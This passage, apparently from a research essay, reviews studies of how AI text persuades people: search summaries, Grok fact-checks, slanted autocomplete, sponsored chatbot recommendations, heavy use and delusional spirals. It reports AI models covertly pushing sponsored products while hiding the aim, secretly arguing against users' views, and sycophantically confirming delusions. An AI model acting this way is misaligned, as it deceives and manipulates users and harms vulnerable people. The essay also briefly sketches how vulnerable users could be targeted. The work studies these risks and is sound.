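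The researchers also considered whether the AI's long, fast messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner. Months later, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans'. This is some evidence that people did more than glance at the AI's messages, though both remaining effects were too small to compare precisely.

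The way an answer appears on screen can change how people judge its content. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site showed some answers gradually, as the model wrote them, and showed stored copies of earlier answers all at once. Across 265 texts, the same answer won 57 percent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Visitors were also more likely to call an answer superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once.

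One possible explanation is that people skim a block of text that fills the screen immediately. Another is that an instant answer looks as though less work went into it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't measure reading, so they can't say which is right.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied whether talking to chatbots changes people's personal values. The typical first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude. The number of words people received did not predict how far their values shifted, although the study could have missed a modest relationship.

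### Moving a claim within the answer

These explanations make different predictions, which an experiment could test. If each claim persuades only when someone reads it, and length may add something of its own, then

effect of the answer = sum over all claims of (chance of reading the claim × its effect if read) + effect of the answer's apparent length

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and each shifts a reader's attitude by 0.3 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025. Someone who reads all ten shifts by 3 points. If the answer's apparent length has no effect, someone who reads only the first three shifts by 0.9 points. If people respond only to apparent length, both readers shift by the same amount.

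Researchers could randomly put the most important claim at the beginning or end of a long AI answer and let people stop reading whenever they like. If people are less likely to believe the claim when it comes last, many may have stopped before reaching it, or people may give more weight to whatever they read first. To separate these explanations, a second pair of groups could click through all the claims one at a time, again with the important claim first or last. If the claim's position matters much more when people are free to stop, the extra difference probably comes from people who never reached the end.

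To test the effect of length, researchers could replace the second half of the answer with filler of the same length that adds no new arguments. If the answer is almost as persuasive as before, people are either responding to its length or not reading that far. A third version without the second half would show which, because it would be less persuasive than the padded one only if length itself impresses people.

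## What about AI text that people never asked for?

A person who puts a question to a chatbot has asked for the answer, even if she skims it or stops halfway. People are also exposed to AI text involuntarily, while they are doing something else. Someone who looks up rent controls on Google may find an AI summary above the links, and someone reading an argument about them on X may scroll past a chatbot's assessment in the replies.

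| Where the AI text appears | What the person chose | What the person did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Above search results | To search, and how to word the query | To get a summary, or what it leaves out |
| In a social media feed | To open the app, and whom to follow | To read posts and replies that an AI wrote |
| In a text box, as a suggestion | To write something | Which way the suggested words lean |
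| In an assistant's recommendations | To ask for help with a purchase | To hear a sales pitch for particular products |

People can ignore the text in all four cases, so involuntary exposure guarantees far less attention than a paid experiment does. But people don't have to accept an invitation to see the text, so it can reach many more of them than a campaign's chatbot can.

### Summaries above search results

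Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults to estimate how often Google searches produced AI summaries in March 2025. Pew repeated the adults' 68,879 searches a few weeks later, and 18 percent produced a summary. Fifty-eight percent of the adults had made at least one such search. By comparison, about 1 percent of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' offer of a dollar typed anything to the researchers' chatbot.

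The wording of a search strongly affects whether Google shows a summary. Summaries appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words, 53 percent of those with ten words or more, and 60 percent of those that began with a question word such as "why". Someone who types "why do rent controls push rents up" is therefore much more likely to get a summary than someone who types "rent controls". Pew's count is a year and a half old, and Google may show summaries more or less often now.

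People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent without one. For some people, the summary may therefore be the only thing they read on the subject. But Pew did not randomly assign the summaries, and they may appear more often on questions with short answers. Someone looking up the population of Leeds might not have clicked on a result even without a summary.

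Half of the summaries were 67 words or shorter, which an average reader can finish in about 17 seconds. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether so little text can change an opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the same results without a summary.

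On a six-point scale, the summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about 8 percent of the scale's range, close to the 6 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for a 200-word political message, although the topics and scales differ. The summaries of harms also changed, by about a third of a point each, what people said they would do and which policies they supported. The summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

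The summaries contained only information that was also in the results below them, so the effect came from selecting and highlighting information rather than adding it. Position also had a small effect, with a summary of harms shifting attitudes about a quarter of a point further at the top of the page than in the middle.

Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits worked better on people who were less familiar with the topic. We would expect this if people are easier to persuade on questions where they have weak prior views. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, and the study found no such pattern in how summaries of harms affected attitudes.

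The researchers suggest that their design resembles the way people come across AI text while browsing. It does in one respect, since the participants didn't ask for the summary. But they were paid, were told to browse the page and could not click on any links. The study of scrolling on Google found that real users often see only part of a summary. Xu and colleagues also deliberately made every summary one-sided, which real summaries may not be.

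### Chatbot replies in social feeds

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers and built chatbots into their platforms instead. When someone on X tags Grok under a post, the answer is public, so the person who wrote the post and everyone else reading the thread can see an answer they didn't ask for.

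*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these requests from the first three months after X added the feature in March 2025. About 80 percent were replies in an existing thread. Thirty-seven percent asked for information, 18 percent asked Grok to check a claim, and 12.5 percent asked it to take part in a debate or supply arguments for one. Politics came up in 38 percent of the exchanges. Seventy-seven percent of the users appeared only once in the sample, though some of them probably made other requests that it missed.

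Few bystanders see Grok's answers. Bobek and colleagues found that the typical Grok reply appeared on a screen 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. This may be partly because people typically tagged Grok five hours after the thread began. Some replies reach far larger audiences, and the median of 44 doesn't show how many people those replies reach in total. Still, most of Grok's answers seem to influence the person who asked, if anyone.

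A bystander who does see a verdict from Grok is about as likely to see it support a post as dispute it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a 10 percent sample of requests from January and February 2026 that used common phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, so users made nearly half a million in those two months. Among the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51 percent true. It named a source or gave a link in 30 percent of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in 60 percent.

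Grok's accuracy is hard to measure, partly because professional fact-checkers often disagree. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5 percent of 100 posts, compared with 64 percent agreement among the fact-checkers. Wack and Warren cite figures from the same team for 188 posts, where the gap was much smaller, with 57.9 percent agreement for Grok and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers.

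Experiments have found different effects of these verdicts on readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI model correctly identified 90 percent of false headlines, but reading its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in the more recent *@Grok Is This True?*, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a verdict came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity.

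Better models may explain the more positive result. Neither experiment shows how many bystanders read such verdicts.

AI text in Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, is harder to miss. If enough raters find a note helpful, it appears directly beneath the post for everyone who sees it. X let AI systems write notes in September 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that AI wrote about 11 percent of the notes rated helpful in December and about 18 percent in the first weeks of January 2026. Human raters decide which notes appear, but no such check applies to Grok's replies. Notes are rare, even on posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren found one displayed on only 3.3 percent of the posts that users had asked Grok to check.

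### How much of the feed did an AI write?

The estimated share of AI-written text varies widely between websites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research that attributed about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 to AI, compared with roughly 40 percent of news contributions on Medium and Quora. More than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. The Reddit figure includes most of a year before ChatGPT was released, so the share in 2024 was probably higher than 2.5 percent.

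*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined a sample of more than 5 million pages from across the web. The share containing AI text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 percent in August 2026. The increase was greatest on the pages least central to the web's network of links and smallest on the most central ones. People presumably visit the central pages more, so AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what they read than of all the text on the web.

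All these figures depend on software that guesses whether an AI wrote a text, and small errors matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose an AI wrote 2.5 percent of posts, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of human posts by mistake. Out of 1,000 posts, it will flag 20 that an AI wrote and about 10 that people wrote, so a third of its accusations are false. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can still recover the right total:

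AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5 percent. But if the researchers wrongly assumed a false-positive rate of 2 percent, they would get 1.3 percent, about half the true share. If an AI had written 25 percent of the posts, the same mistake would lower the estimate only to 24 percent. The estimate for the whole web is therefore more trustworthy than the one for Reddit, especially since the web researchers used several detectors and corrected for both kinds of error.

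Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't show whose opinion a post expresses. If someone asks a chatbot to tidy up his complaint about rents and posts the result, the text is AI-written but the argument is his own. A network of automated accounts posting the same complaint is a different kind of threat, but a count of AI-written posts doesn't distinguish between the two.

Labels could help readers if platforms applied them reliably. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined 10,722 social media posts and found that newer ones were more likely to carry an AI label, with a sharp rise on YouTube for posts uploaded in the third quarter of 2026. This may mean platforms have become better at labelling, or just that people are posting more AI content. The study covers deepfakes and 3D-rendered content, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms label ordinary text.

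### Suggestions that appear while people write

Email programs, word processors and social media sites now offer to finish people's sentences. A person who accepts a suggestion just to save typing may end up making an argument she had not planned.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

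People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. The two assistants changed people's writing more than their opinions, by 0.5 standard deviations compared with about 0.2.

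Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 percent said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30 percent when it disagreed.

Paying participants could have distorted these results in either direction. People who want to finish a paid task have a reason to accept whatever the assistant offers, and the assistant swayed the writing of people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as that of people who took four to six minutes. On the other hand, hardly anyone writes five sentences about the effects of social media unless asked, and people who use these tools for invoices and birthday messages will rarely see a suggestion with a political slant.

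*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended the research to more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggestions. Particle.news is a news aggregator, so its figure needs checking against the paper. If the figure is right, reading a suggestion may be enough to influence someone.

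Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when his team warned people about the bias before the task or told them about it afterwards.

Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been told beforehand that its training data leaned towards the other party's sources. Telling people that an AI favours their political opponents gives them a specific reason to distrust it, which a general warning about bias does not. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than autocomplete suggestions in their own writing.

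### Sponsored recommendations in a chat

Someone who asks an assistant to suggest a novel has chosen to hear its recommendations, but if a publisher has paid for one of them, she also gets an advertisement she did not ask for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A computer secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

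Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five current AI models, which recommended books in a swipeable row. In one version, the assistant put the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the others, it had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. The last column of the table gives each group's average score for spotting the promotion. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and everyone else's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

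| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

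Moving from a search page to a chat by itself raised the share by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade raised it by another 34 points. All five models had similar effects.

The assistants praised the sponsored books, but making the alternatives sound worse was more closely associated with people choosing a sponsored one. The assistants added caveats to their descriptions of other books or described them briefly and flatly, while giving the sponsored ones an average of 67 extra words. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused people to choose a sponsored book. If the flat descriptions did, users would find the persuasion hard to detect, because it consists partly of what the assistant leaves out.

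The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is also limited because the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one instead of randomly assigning people between them. Even a reduction of 12 points would leave the assistant far more effective than the search page.

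An assistant told to hide its aim was less persuasive because it toned down its sales pitch. It still sold about 50 percent more sponsored books than the chat that only put them first. A company that cares about its reputation might accept weaker persuasion, since only 15 percent of the people who used this assistant reported noticing any bias.

After choosing a book, each participant could swap it for a dollar, and between 61 and 70 percent of each group did. People who had heard a sales pitch kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. It may also mean that many participants saw little difference between the books, which would make them easy to steer. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the groups with a persuasive assistant, the share keeping their book fell by about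 5 percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept one.

People spending their own money on a laptop or a pension would probably be harder to steer. But they might depend more on the assistant, since few people know enough about pensions to notice that it has described the best one in only half a sentence.

### A small effect on many people

AI text that people never asked for may change each reader only slightly and still matter more than a persuasive conversation, because it reaches many more people. In a hypothetical example, a slanted search summary moves a million readers by an average of 0.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, while a campaign's chatbot moves 1,000 people by 10 points each.

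| | People reached | Average effect | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary | 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 200,000 points |
| Chatbot conversation | 1,000 | 10 points | 10,000 points |

The summary produces 20 times as much total opinion change as the chatbot, and would match it even if the summary's average effect were only 0.01 points. The ratio is the same for the number of people who change sides, if opinions are spread evenly along the scale. A shift of 0.2 points then moves 0.2 percent of the million readers across the midpoint, or 2,000 people, while a shift of 10 points moves 10 percent of the 1,000 chatbot users, or 100 people.

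Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The summary in this example would need to reach 10 million readers to move that many people across the midpoint, or reach one million with an average effect of two points.

The effect of 0.2 points is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Xu and colleagues found a shift of about 8 points out of 100 among people who were paid to look at the page. If one Google user in forty read a slanted summary as closely as those participants did and the rest ignored it, the average effect would be 0.2 points. Nobody has measured the real proportion. The participants in the writing and shopping experiments were also paid, so those effects may also be larger than they would be in daily life.

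The effects on individual readers add up only if the text pushes everyone the same way. If a million readers see summaries with different slants, the effects may cancel out, whereas a campaign's chatbot always argues for the campaign. The danger is therefore greatest when one company's system gives nearly everyone the same slanted answer, even if nobody intended the slant.

Such an effect would also be very hard to detect. With answers as varied as those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, an experiment would need about 250,000 people in each group.

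## Does self-selection reduce the risk or concentrate it?

Chatbot conversations may reach far fewer people than search summaries, but those people choose to start them and decide when to stop. That choice might protect most people from persuasion, but it might also give the most exposure to the people who are easiest to influence.

### Why choice might protect people

Most people never start a political conversation with an AI, even for the dollar that Chen and colleagues offered. Those who do probably follow politics, which may make them harder to persuade. The people who would be persuaded most may be those who would rather read about groceries. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment on partisan news.

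People at home can also close the app if they feel pushed, or switch to a more agreeable chatbot that would mostly tell them what they already thought. By this argument, the laboratory average overstates the danger because it includes the effect on people who would have avoided the conversation.

### Why choice might concentrate harm

Whatever makes people easy to influence may also lead them to use chatbots more. A person who trusts chatbots has reason both to consult them often and to believe their answers. A lonely person has more free time to talk to a chatbot and fewer friends to tell them when an idea sounds wrong. Someone who is losing touch with reality may find that a chatbot will discuss their theory at any hour, even after everyone else has stopped listening.

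These people would barely affect the result of a typical persuasion experiment, because it gives everyone roughly the same ten minutes of exposure and reports the average. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute argues in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, that people differ in how susceptible they are and that influence can build up over repeated exposure. Long conversations may also be riskier per minute. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists them among the situations in which ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening.

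### Combining exposure and effect

Both arguments concern the relationship between how long people talk and how strongly they respond. If a person's total change is her hours of conversation multiplied by her change per hour, then across a population

average impact = average exposure × average effect + covariance of exposure and effect

The *covariance* is positive if the people who talk most also change most per hour, and negative if they change least. To calculate it, researchers would multiply each person's difference from the average exposure by their difference from the average effect per hour, then average the results.

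Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 talk to a slanted chatbot for 21 hours a month, and the other 950 talk to it for one hour. The average is two hours, and the 50 account for just over half of all the conversation time. Suppose also that the 950 each move one point per hour on a 0-to-100 scale. The table shows the results if the 50 heavy users are less persuadable than the others and if they are more persuadable.

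| | Heavy users less persuadable | Heavy users more persuadable |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on heavy users, per hour | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Average effect across all 1,000, per hour | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Average exposure × average effect | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| Covariance | −0.76 | +0.95 |
| **Average impact** | **1.16** | **3.05** |
| Total change in each heavy user | 4.2 | 42 |
| Total change in everyone else | 1 | 1 |

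Multiplying the two averages and ignoring the covariance gives an estimate of about two points in either case. That estimate is about two-thirds too high if heavy users are hard to persuade and nearly a third too low if they are easily persuaded.

The formula also covers a single message that people either read or skip. In the earlier example of the rent control article, 20 percent chose to read it, the average effect was 10 points, and the average effect among those who chose to read it was 5. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × (5 − 10) = −1, and the average impact is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point.

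The example with 1,000 people assumes that the twentieth hour of conversation persuades as much as the first, which is unlikely. If someone's views shift ten points in the first hour and then stop changing, her average over 21 hours is about half a point per hour. This lowers the covariance even if she is no more stubborn than anyone else. However, later hours could persuade more than early ones if users grow attached to a chatbot or its safeguards weaken.

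### Elections and individuals

The 50 heavy users have only 50 votes, however much their views change. If half of them already supported the campaign's candidate, the campaign can gain at most 25 supporters from this group, or 2.5 percent of the 1,000. That could decide a close race, but once those 25 had switched, more hours of conversation with the group would add no votes. A small shift among the other 950 may matter just as much to the result.

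The average effect hardly matters to an individual. Suppose one person in 1,000 moves 50 points towards believing that his neighbours are spying on him, and nobody else changes. The average effect is 0.05 points, which almost any experiment would report as no effect. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group would probably not include such a person.

A low average effect can be reassuring about elections but is almost no evidence about the danger to a few users. Judging that danger requires evidence about who becomes a heavy user (selection) and what heavy use does to them (causation). If heavy users are lonelier than other people, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or the chatbot may have made them lonelier. Even proof that heavy use causes loneliness wouldn't establish the sign of the covariance, which depends on whether an hour of use affects heavy users more than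 it would affect everyone else.

### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two figures into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

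These figures show that many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not that it caused their distress. Some were presumably suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have found help there. As OpenAI points out, distress exists in every society, so a service with more users will have more distressed users even if it harms nobody. Because these conversations are so rare, a small change in how the company detects them can also change the estimated totals considerably.

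OpenAI also says that a model update reduced the share of unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65 to 80 percent, judged against its own guidelines. If that is right, each conversation may now be less risky for distressed users, even if just as many of them use the model.

### What happens in the conversations?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what Anthropic's assistant, Claude, said to such people. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations from a week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to hand personal decisions over to it.

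Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. At those rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

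The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, as did about 5 percent of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mostly discusses her marriage.

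When Claude misled people, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already suspected, and rarely by inventing things. Users then built on its agreement and asked for more. In some conversations, users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right. The researchers found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret.

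Users who were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more inclined to treat it as an authority had more of these conversations. This fits the argument that self-selection concentrates the risk, but the reason may be that vulnerable people bring Claude more questions on which it could mislead them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether a hundred troubling conversations came from a hundred people or from one, or whether anyone got worse over time.

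Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than usual. If people return to the kinds of conversations they approve of, exposure to the most distorting ones will grow fastest. But few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. The same problem affects the finding that troubling conversations became more common in the ratings data during 2025. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or a different group may have started leaving ratings.

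### Do people become lonely because they talk to chatbots?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to separate the effects of heavy ChatGPT use from differences in who uses it heavily. They examined about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most rarely or never showed any particular sign of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. In the top tenth, such signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over time, the signs mostly became less common or stayed the same, but a small group showed them more and more, so heavy use alone doesn't reliably identify who is getting worse.

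The two organisations also ran the four-week trial in which participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that participants' average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. People who spent more time on ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, after controlling for their starting levels. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that this surprised the researchers, who had expected voice mode to matter more.

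Participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in use. Use correlated more strongly with the later change in socialising, at −0.22, though this accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. Initial isolation therefore can't explain much of that link. But a breakup halfway through the month, for example, could have led someone both to stop going out and to talk to ChatGPT more.

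Ordinary usage data can be misleading about the effects of voice mode. In everyday use of ChatGPT, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional. Apparently, people who wanted an emotional conversation had chosen to have it aloud.

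Random assignment also showed that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned an expressive voice version spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day on it, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. A company can therefore create heavier users as well as attract them. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely.

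### Making a chatbot friendlier

Stronger evidence of causation comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, and either emotional topics or British politics.

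The results support parts of both arguments. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendliest version was less appealing than a moderately friendly one. So people do tire of a chatbot, and they may withdraw from one that is too friendly.

Yet people with the friendlier versions also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later.

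Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their feelings about the AI changed over the month. Forty-five percent came to like it more and want it more, and 18 percent came to like it less and want it less. Another 14 percent liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

That 23 percent is hard to interpret by itself, because random changes in people's ratings would put some of them in each group. Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. With emotional topics as well, it was about one more for every 11. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the one-in-23 result would be borderline on the usual two-sided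 test. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

Everyone in the daily trial had the same schedule, and 89 percent completed it. The trial therefore shows how regular exposure affects a broad sample of adults, but not how it affects people who would seek it out. Those people may differ a great deal. In the year before the trial, a third of participants used AI for company or emotional support, and 4 percent did so daily. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so.

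The trial's main results also concern attachment and wellbeing, not opinions. Gausen suggests that an AI could use the rapport it builds to persuade someone more effectively. This is plausible, but a person might become fond of a chatbot and still ignore its views on rent controls.

### Delusional spirals

The most serious cases are the hardest to count. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a growing clinical literature on psychiatric harm after long periods of chatbot use. Researchers in this literature suggest that feedback loops worsen people's condition. In such a loop, a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. He treats its agreement as new evidence, states a stronger version, and the chatbot agrees again. A friend would probably interrupt this, but an isolated user may not have a friend to ask.

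*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the chat records of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers left out records that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can describe how delusional spirals unfold but not how often they happen. The sample also excludes anyone who had the same conversations but was not harmed. The records can't show whether a participant would have become delusional without the chatbot.

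These cases are still concerning because a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't start. If a chatbot's agreement leads someone who already has paranoid thoughts to cut off his family, the chatbot is partly responsible for that outcome, even though selection explains why he was at risk.

### Could someone target the people who respond most?

Heavy users select themselves, but a campaign or company could also choose whom to approach. Such targeting is an attempt to make the covariance in the formula positive.

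The gain depends on how well the campaign can predict people's responses. Suppose a conversation moves half of voters by 15 points and the other half by 5. A campaign that could perfectly identify the more responsive half would raise its average effect from 10 points to 15. If 60 percent of the voters it picked came from that half, the average would rise to just 11. The chosen voters would still have to agree to talk.

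Predicting responses is difficult because nobody can observe the effect on a single person. Each participant either has the persuasive conversation or doesn't, so researchers can compare only groups. They have found that some groups respond more than others. Costello and colleagues' chatbot, for example, had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more, but a campaign's voter list is unlikely to record that trust.

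The company that runs a chatbot could guess from people's conversations which users are vulnerable. Fang and colleagues propose signs that might help platforms recognise these users, including long daily use, frequent requests for emotional support and seeing the chatbot as a friend. An unscrupulous company could use the same signs to exploit them. But the researchers drew the signs from separate correlations and did not test how well the signs predict what happens to a particular person.

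Even a crude prediction could be useful to someone who doesn't care about mistakes. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are emotionally reliant on a chatbot, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 reliant users and 9,985 others, so nearly nine in ten of the people flagged would be there by mistake. Those errors would be a serious problem for a company deciding whose conversations to interrupt with a crisis line, but a fraudster could still reach 90 percent of his targets by messaging about 1 percent of users.

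Experiments on personalisation don't settle how well targeting would work. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made an AI only slightly more persuasive. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed. Both teams assigned people at random, so they tested whether an AI does better when it adapts what it says to the listener, but not whether it does better when someone picks the listeners.

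A company could also end up favouring susceptible users without making a list of them. Developers often train chatbots with a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that one such model sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. If users who want constant agreement also give the most feedback, training on that feedback could make a chatbot agree more with everyone, which would affect the heaviest users most.

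## How far should a laboratory effect be discounted?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a laboratory conversation with ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36.

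Dividing 0.034 by 0.36 gives a discount factor of 0.09. But on a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, which gives a factor of 0.05.

Both figures are also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error on 0.034 would be between about 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how well people's earlier answers predicted their later ones. The true factor could be zero or as high as a quarter or a third.

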